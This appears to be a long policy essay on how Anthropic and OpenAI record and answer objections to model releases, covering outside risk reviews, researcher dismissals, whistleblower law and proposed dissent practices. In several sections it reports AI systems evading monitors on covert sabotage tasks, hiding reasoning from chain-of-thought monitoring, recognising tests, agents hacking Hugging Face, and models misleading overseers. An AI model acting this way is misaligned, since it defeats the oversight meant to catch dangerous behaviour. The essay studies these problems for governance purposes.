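### When Anthropic must invite outside critics

Anthropic's rules deal most directly with disagreement in external review, in which an outside body that can see non-public material assesses a developer's risk analysis. The reviewers must say whether they disagree with any of the Risk Report's key claims and give their reasons. They also comment on the strength of the analysis, whether the redactions are justified, and how to reduce the risks. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's behaviour during the review.

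Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company. Since April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the choice.

But a review is mandatory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether she agrees with the conclusions. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also counts as highly capable if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because AI is automating the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

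A model could therefore be capable of replacing Anthropic's entire research staff without triggering a mandatory review, as long as the public report was nearly complete. The reasoning is presumably that outsiders could then check the published argument themselves, though they could not question the staff who ran the tests. The Trust can ask for a review of any report, and may request that it be private.

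Anthropic itself determines whether a model is highly capable, and no test score is decisive. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, the blogger thezvi writes that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. These scores don't show that the new model is close to replacing the whole research staff, but the condition for a mandatory review may soon be met.

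Outside reviewers' criticism could also appear more than a month after the chief executive made his decision, about models that customers are already using. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

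### The 2025 sabotage report

Anthropic tried this kind of review before writing it into the policy. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers "sabotage risk", the risk that an AI model would act on its own in harmful ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two critical reviews, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

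The report, Anthropic (2025), focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began. It concluded that the sabotage risk was very low but not fully negligible. Part of the argument was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks. The model can write out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic can search this text for signs of bad intentions.

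In one test, Anthropic gave models an innocent main task and a harmful side task to complete without an automated monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning, it always mentioned the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that such a model could have a lasting deceptive motive and show almost no sign of it anywhere else.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) questioned whether evidence about complex tasks could support that conclusion. Leaving a bad motive out of the written reasoning might be easy, even though carrying out secret sabotage is hard. If training had penalised the model for writing down harmful intentions, the model could have learned to omit them without planning to deceive anyone. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought the tests in the report might not reveal it.

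Whether METR was right depended partly on how Anthropic had trained the model, which only Anthropic could check. METR sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged in the published version that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning.

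METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, but with slightly less confidence. It thought such hidden reasoning was unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Anthropic says it has moved away from that sort of training in newer models, and Bowman and colleagues say the drafting and the reviews supported changes to how it trains them. So a written objection, put to people who were expected to reply, corrected a mistake about the evidence and may have helped change the company's practice.

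METR rated two other objections as significant. The model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The report also didn't explain how Anthropic had decided that certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models, would be too complex for Opus 4. METR graded every objection as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection made a particular claim more doubtful without threatening the overall conclusion, and METR found no critical ones. Readers can tell from these grades how much each disagreement matters, which they couldn't tell from the phrase "some believe" in the 2002 white paper on Iraq.

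Bowman and colleagues, who wrote the Anthropic report, answered more vaguely. They wrote that they largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. They decided to publish without waiting for a consensus. They didn't say in their announcement which concerns they rejected or why. Readers have to infer their answer on hidden reasoning from the revised report.

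The published review also understates how much METR and Anthropic disagreed earlier on. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Since some of those 12 were new, more than 11 of the original 23 must have been dropped. METR says that the published risk report addresses many of the issues it had raised, so most of them were probably dropped for good reason. But anyone who wants to know how often outside criticism changes Anthropic's mind would also need the earlier versions.

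### How independent the review was

A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to read METR's review before publication. METR says both sides understood this as a check for leaks, and that Anthropic changed nothing. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions. By publication it had interviewed one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with those answers.

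METR has acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its process would not have been reliable if a company had tried to game it. Anthropic corrected its mistake about training even though the correction weakened its own case, which is evidence of good faith. But METR could not have discovered the mistake on its own, and a less honest company could have repeated its first answer.

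METR also had time to keep asking questions, since it received the draft on 20 August and published almost ten weeks later, on 28 October. The current policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. A team that has done the work before may be faster, but a shorter deadline leaves less time for a second round of questions, which is when the mistake was discovered.

The pilot was also an easy case because Opus 4 was already in use, so Anthropic did not need the report to justify a release. Sam Bowman, the report's lead author, said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, that both sets of reviewers disputed some details or framings but agreed with the conclusion. The pilot did not show what Anthropic would do if a reviewer said that a profitable new model was too dangerous to release.

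### Reviews in 2026

Anthropic continued the practice in February 2026 by publishing a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised such reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it was finding it harder to rule out that these models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

METR (2026) reviewed this report twice, first as it stood on 11 February and then in a revised draft received on 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences, so outsiders can follow how its opinion changed as Anthropic revised the text. This is a clear improvement on the pilot. METR also saw five passages missing from the public version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

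The Stress-Testing team also reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic shared a draft of that review with METR. The current policy lets Anthropic keep internal reviews like this private, so the public is more likely to see an outsider's objections than those of the employees who know the models best. Anthropic did show the redacted passages to the Stress-Testing team and its other technical staff, so a large group inside the company could compare the public argument with the full one.

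Outside reviews have since extended to Risk Reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the section of the February 2026 Risk Report on AI systems automating AI research. METR had no complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence. It said AI might speed up research substantially before automating it completely, which could add to the danger. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more employees about how they use the models and offer finer-grained answer choices.

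Anthropic seems to have sought these reviews voluntarily, since it had determined that Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold. That speaks well of the company, but a company can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, which is most likely when a reviewer disagrees with a release.

### What the law adds

By May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document on its safety rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says both the act and the code require a published framework and a written report on each covered model. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in documents separate from its safety policy.

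The legal framework covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework does. It applies to risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An adviser who feared an accident that might kill 200 people could raise it under the legal framework, but might be told it was too small for the Preparedness Framework.

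OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts contribute where appropriate. This is the closest the Preparedness Framework comes to preserving a dissenter's argument. For example, the invented company's seven advisers disagreed about a release because the safety tests covered only short tasks. Under a similar rule, the company could record that its justification would fail if customers ran the system for days at a time.

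The file would then preserve the dissenters' main reason, and a later reader could check whether customers were running the system for days. But the file would describe this as something that might happen, when two of the seven advisers were certain it would. The reader could not tell that anyone had objected.

OpenAI also says it will update its report on a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses that raise the risk, and a serious incident. An expert's objection could draw attention to any of these, but OpenAI doesn't list such an objection as a reason for an update.

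OpenAI's account of the two sets of rules mentions no duty to keep a record of internal dissent or to pass a minority view to the board. OpenAI wrote the document to show that it complies, so it had good reason to include such a duty if it knew of one. Still, a company's summary is weaker evidence than the legal texts because it may omit things. The document refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment, and that framework does not mention members who disagree.

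### The promises compared

The table shows how the two companies' rules treat disagreement about how dangerous a model is. It leaves out reports that someone broke the rules.

| | Recorded | Sent to the board | Answered | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: member of the Safety Advisory Group | The group's decision and reasoning, with no provision for a minority view | Only if the board or its committee asks | No duty to reply | Reasoning for major deployments, with no duty to mention dissent |
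| Anthropic: employee commenting on a Risk Report | Internal feedback, in no set form | Yes, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | No duty to reply | No duty to publish |
| Anthropic: outside reviewer of a Risk Report | A written review that states any disagreements and the reasons for them | No separate rule | No duty to reply | Yes, unless the Trust asks for a private review |

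## How objections inside AI companies became public

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to publish an employee's disagreement about a release. Outsiders usually learn of such a disagreement because an employee resigned, signed an open letter, talked to a reporter, gave evidence, or disputed the company's reason for dismissing them. These cases can show what one person objected to and how the company replied, but not how common the objection was.

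### The dismissal of three researchers at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of the newspaper's reporters then named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

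Balesni's main objection was about the written reasoning that staff use to monitor models. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a longer Journal report, some staff at AI companies spent the summer discussing designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

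After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company let METR carry out a limited inquiry, and Greenblatt helped read the logs. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang had signed a public letter asking for slower AI development.

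On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's new model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. They deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the site's source.

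The three fired OpenAI employees give different accounts of why they were dismissed. In posts quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he communicated with METR and that "nothing was put in writing". OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

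The three then wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and to let its researchers keep talking to outside experts. They also asked for written rules on such contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

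In their letter, the three wrote that staff had been able to "disagree openly" and that OpenAI had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while they worked on it, and they said they had followed the norms of the time. They feared a chilling effect because former colleagues no longer knew which contacts were safe.

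OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a note reproduced by Financial Express. They agreed with the main technical recommendation, that companies, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping advanced models monitorable. But they disagreed about why three of its advocates had lost their jobs. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

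### What outsiders can and cannot check

The technical objection is easier to confirm than the reason for the dismissals. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in early September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had deployed such a model only weeks after the company's agents had evaded safeguards and hacked other firms (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

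OpenAI has not publicly explained what information the researchers mishandled. Even proof that they broke a rule would not show that the company would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for doing the same. An investigator would need the written policy as it stood that summer, the findings of the internal inquiry, and a record of what happened to other employees who used Signal with outsiders.

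Korbak calls the disappearing Signal messages a "basic security best practice". OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. If the messages are gone, both sides have lost the best evidence of whether the researchers shared anything confidential.

Before the dismissals, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. His post supports the researchers' claim that open criticism was normal at OpenAI. It also supports the company's claim that it tolerated criticism, at least until that autumn.

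The evidence for a chilling effect is second-hand. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. Those colleagues have not said so under their own names, though fear would also explain that.

OpenAI had dismissed critics for disputed reasons before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In February 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws*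 (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). These cases don't show whether critics fared worse than other employees, because newspapers are more likely to report a critic's dismissal, and the number of quiet employees OpenAI dismissed for similar conduct is unknown.

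Some of what the three asked for has since happened. On 22 October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, although METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement with METR the week before. Anthropic excluded model architectures, the subject of Balesni's proposal, because it thought the information was too likely to leak.

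Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October about three people the company had dismissed. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November.

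The lawmakers also described an earlier objection that may matter more than the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees raised a specific danger early enough for executives to act on it, and the executives replied with a reason.

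OpenAI says that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring would have helped, though a known attack is easier to catch than an unknown one. The public knows of the two employees' warnings only from lawmakers who cite a newspaper's account of what employees said. A dated e-mail would show how specific the warnings were. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from them on 31 August.

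### Resignation statements

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". In an interview reprinted by The Irish Times, he said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his fear that AI was developing faster than companies could control it, and called his decision to leave "mostly a gradual emotional thing". He was objecting to the whole industry's pace, so his statement does not identify a decision that an adviser could have opposed or a manager reversed.

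Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed. Coxon may have affected the timing, but his view was already common among colleagues. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more informative because he had overseen the safety reports published with 12 major releases and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework (Voice of Sikkim, *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening safeguards. He thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grew as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers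 of redundancy and slower planning.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also reports that OpenAI promised broader outside evaluation and faster detection of misbehaviour during training. Neither point addresses Robinson's claim that learning from failures is itself the wrong method for such systems.

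Robinson wrote his essay after the fact, and he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. But the 12 reports date from the releases, so a researcher could check whether they disclosed the weaknesses he now describes. If they did, he was telling the public about the risks all along and later changed his mind about whether they were acceptable. Otherwise, the researcher could ask whether he raised the weaknesses in drafts and, if so, who removed them.

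Other resignation statements vary in how specific they are. Jan Leike, who co-led a team on controlling very capable AI, left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's dealings with the US military. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, she cited surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that could kill without human authorisation. Kalinowski's statement would be more useful to a board, because its members could ask whether the contract ruled out those two uses.

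### Open letters and exit agreements

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

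OpenAI answered that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate". It pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories also wanted employees to be able to send concerns to recipients outside the company.

The letter followed a dispute over what people leaving OpenAI had to sign. Press reports in May 2024 revealed that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The terms also barred them from disclosing that the promise existed. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back and was dropping the terms. Senators still asked it to commit to not enforcing the old agreements and to remove any other provision that could penalise staff for raising concerns, according to Whistleblower Network News.

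These agreements gave some people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 a financial reason to keep quiet, so silence from that group is weak evidence of what they thought. For the same reason, more public criticism from former staff in later years would not be enough to show that disagreement had grown.

Staff have since organised far larger letters without resigning. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, employees of the main AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they made up about 8–10% of all staff at the leading companies.

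If her guess is about right, support for slowing down goes well beyond the few people who resigned. But the signatories endorsed one general text and may have had different reasons for signing. Someone who thinks Astra is safe could still want governments to prepare for its successors. The other 90% may have disagreed with the letter, not seen it, or been afraid to sign it.

### Press interviews

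On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling to control unreleased models much more capable than the public ones. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described models that had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Business Today reported that some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

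One anonymous researcher argued that if models become smarter than the people checking them, the models will be able to trick those people, and many existing safety methods will stop working (Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*). The argument depends on how soon a model's ability to deceive exceeds the available means of detecting it. Someone could reply that less capable but trusted models can help with the checking, or that researchers can inspect a model's internal workings, but an anonymous source in a news report can't answer those replies.

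OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Both companies acknowledged a problem, but neither said whether the models in the report were under control.

Two dozen people are well under 1% of the two companies' staff, but many others may agree with them, since reporters speak to the people they can reach. It is also unclear how many of the sources had objected themselves and how many were describing colleagues. The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but poor evidence of how widespread each position is.

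In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board approved it. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed after publication that the test had taken place without prior review. The Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan cited the episode in a letter to Altman. Because Kokotajlo specified the test, the place and the missing approval, Microsoft could check his claim in a way that no company could check a general claim that executives care more about profit than safety.

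### Court papers and testimony

A lawsuit can expose documents that their authors never meant to publish. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, under oath in October 2025. He confirmed that in autumn 2023, while on the board, he had written a 52-page memorandum for the independent directors about Sam Altman, the chief executive. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing e-mail because he feared it would leak. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

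The memorandum is a contemporaneous record, but it should not count as a scientist's objection to releasing a model, because most of what the public knows of it concerns Altman's conduct towards colleagues. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported one item that comes closer to such an objection. She wrote that the memorandum described Altman telling a colleague that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety board's review, and that the company's top lawyer then denied having said this. The complaint was that Altman had misstated a fact about the review, so it would stand even if the model were safe. A law firm that OpenAI hired to examine the affair concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

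A third kind of objection in the same lawsuit concerned who would control future deployments rather than a particular model. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked the court to hear their concerns about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. In a related campaign, Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said that leaders had repeatedly told staff the company's main legal duty was to humanity. OpenAI replied that its non-profit parent would emerge stronger (NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort*).

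Testimony to a legislature is less common. William Saunders, another researcher who had left OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers there could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Lying to Congress is a crime, so saying this in testimony was riskier than posting it on social media.

### What whistleblower law covers

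California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in May 2025, would add federal protection.

| | What the employee must reasonably believe | Whom she may tell |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or it has broken the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
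| EU law | The company has broken the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority. The public, only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger |
| Proposed US act | The company has broken federal law, left its AI open to theft, or failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior |

SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also meet the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The act would therefore probably not have protected the executive who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, however serious the harm to individual users.

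Balesni's case is harder. He had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. That outcome would be catastrophic, but his estimate was about AI in general rather than a specific danger from OpenAI's activities. He also argued that opaque designs would make future dangers harder to notice, which a court might find too indirect.

Legal protections may not cover reasoned disagreement, even when everyone accepts the facts. Two advisers may agree that a release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether the benefits justify it. The one who objects has no hidden danger or broken rule to report, only a different view of how much risk is acceptable. EU law gives her a slightly stronger case, because the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce certain risks, and she could argue that a careless assessment broke that duty. The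 proposed US act would give her the strongest case, because whether a company responded "appropriately" to a danger is a matter of judgement.

All three lists of recipients omit outside evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for how he talked to METR, SB 53 might not help him. He would have a better case if he could show that warnings he gave his managers contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway, and a court would probably see the reasons OpenAI has kept private.

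SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the person who filed a report, and share reports and responses with directors each quarter. An objection that meets the danger test therefore has a legal route to the board, even if the company's own safety framework doesn't provide one.

### Who appears in the public cases

Outsiders hear from an unrepresentative group of objectors. Leaving is easier for someone with savings and other job offers, and Robinson and Leike were senior enough for newspapers to report their reasons. A junior engineer on a work visa with the same doubts has more to lose and a smaller audience. Nearly all the public objectors think their company is too reckless. An employee who thinks it is too cautious, and that delaying a useful model leads to deaths, can make her case internally because the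 company already has commercial reasons to listen.

The cases also under-represent objections that succeeded. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it performed poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception. Staff may have disagreed about the decision, but those who supported it had no reason to resign, and those who opposed it had little to gain by complaining that OpenAI had been too careful. Departures alone would not reveal such a disagreement.

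## Practices that would keep objections to AI deployments on the record

An AI company that wanted to keep its advisers' objections on the record could combine seven practices. Advisers would write down their own judgements before discussing a release, and anyone who still disagreed afterwards would attach a dissent to the decision paper in their own words. The decision-maker would reply in writing. The dissent would also go straight to the board and an outside body, and someone the decision-maker doesn't control would keep the file. The company would publish the file on a set date and declare any redactions. Reviewers would later compare both sides' predictions with what happened.

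Most of these practices appear in proposals from 2025 and 2026. The exceptions are the separate judgements at the start and the review of predictions at the end, which are inferred from research in other fields. Nobody seems to have proposed either as a way of handling dissent. No AI company is known to have tried all of these practices together.

### Writing the dissent

Before the meeting, each adviser would write down a probability of severe harm and the facts behind it. A secretary would circulate the facts but keep the probabilities sealed until the advisers had discussed the facts. The group experiments support both estimating separately and sharing facts before preferences.

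The closest precedent is structured expert judgement, which collects probabilities from experts and gives more weight to those who have proved accurate. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, recommends it for safety questions with little direct evidence, as a way to measure uncertainty rather than to protect dissent. It would take each adviser an hour or two. Advisers might start defending their first answers, so the secretary should let them revise their answers and should keep both versions. There is fairly good evidence that the method works for numerical estimates, but that evidence doesn't come from executives deciding on a release.

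A premortem could help advisers who don't know where to start. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes the method. The team assumes that the project has already failed and lists possible reasons, which makes it acceptable for members to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, proposes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that government agency scientists put their disagreements into the official record before independent experts review the agency's analysis. The reviewers would then give the dissent the same scrutiny as the analysis, because Wagner doesn't want individual scientists to have unchecked authority to challenge an agency's findings. Anthropic did something similar when it showed METR a draft of its stress-testing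 team's review of Claude Opus 4.6.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological dangers, includes an invented example of what a company might publish. In it, three of eight safety staff disagree with the risk rating. One is more worried by what observers noticed during a test than by its measured results. Another wants four to six more weeks of attempts to misuse the model. The third thinks the company should plan for the model to cross a danger threshold within three months. Describing each objection shows readers that the three disagree for different reasons, which they might not realize from the count alone. But the example paraphrases the dissenters, so a manager could still soften their arguments.

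Dissents can also disappear when an organisation updates its methods. Kroll and colleagues recount that a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. If someone had attached the original result to the bank's investment decisions, later readers would have seen the warning whatever the new model showed.

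The closest precedent for attaching a dissent is the 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb, which had two signed annexes. The main drawback is a longer decision paper, but limiting the dissent to one page, with the evidence attached behind it, would keep the length manageable. Archives and inquiries provide strong evidence that summaries leave out dissenters' reasons, but nobody has compared decisions made with and without the dissenters' own text.

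### Getting an answer

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for AI companies. Before acting, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It would add the outcome later. The record would show whether the decider accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge, and name anyone who overrode a warning. The rule would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because a release is the last of possibly hundreds of decisions.

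A written answer to an objection is useful only if the decision-maker understood the objection. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker list what she doesn't understand about the safety case and whether her decision depends on each gap. If her decision depends on a gap, she has to close it, explain why she can trust someone else's understanding, or not decide. The paper also suggests checking whether dissenting expert views have been "represented or smoothed away".

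They worry that AI-generated documents can look coherent when nobody understands them. A chief executive could now have a model draft a fluent reply to any dissent within seconds. One test they suggest is having the decision-maker defend the case without automated help. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument of a book about AI and human extinction, but no decision-maker has yet taken the tests.

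The closest precedent for a written answer to an objection is a ruling by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Preparing these answers would mainly take up senior managers' time. Experiments on accountability suggest that the manager responsible for a release should write the answer before announcing it, knowing that an informed reader will examine what she writes.

For a centralised AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an internal audit team examine technical dissents. Dissenters could stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent them, and could appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the US Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether whistleblower law covers the use of dissent channels, and recommends that Congress amend the law so that it does. Kroll and colleagues conclude from past disasters that dissent needs protected channels, standing and a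 real capacity to affect decisions. They argue that an official critic without independence, influence, access to information and protection from retaliation may only create the appearance of scrutiny.

### Getting past the decider

The proposals differ most on who outside management should receive an objection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out several options for outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Evaluators could have no formal route for serious concerns, report them to a senior employee responsible for safety, or take unresolved ones to an independent body such as the board. The paper warns that companies may be less willing to participate voluntarily if evaluators can report directly to government.

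*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example in which a company sends the majority and dissenting views to two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead propose an independent body funded by all the participating companies. A concern would go to a named senior person, then the board, then this body, with a time limit for each step.

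How much should be reported to government depends largely on whether companies can refuse to take part. Under a voluntary scheme, reporting only imminent threats and possible crimes may be better than having companies withdraw. That argument would be much weaker if the law required companies to participate. An outside body funded by several companies is a reasonable compromise, though the companies could still weaken it by withholding money or access.

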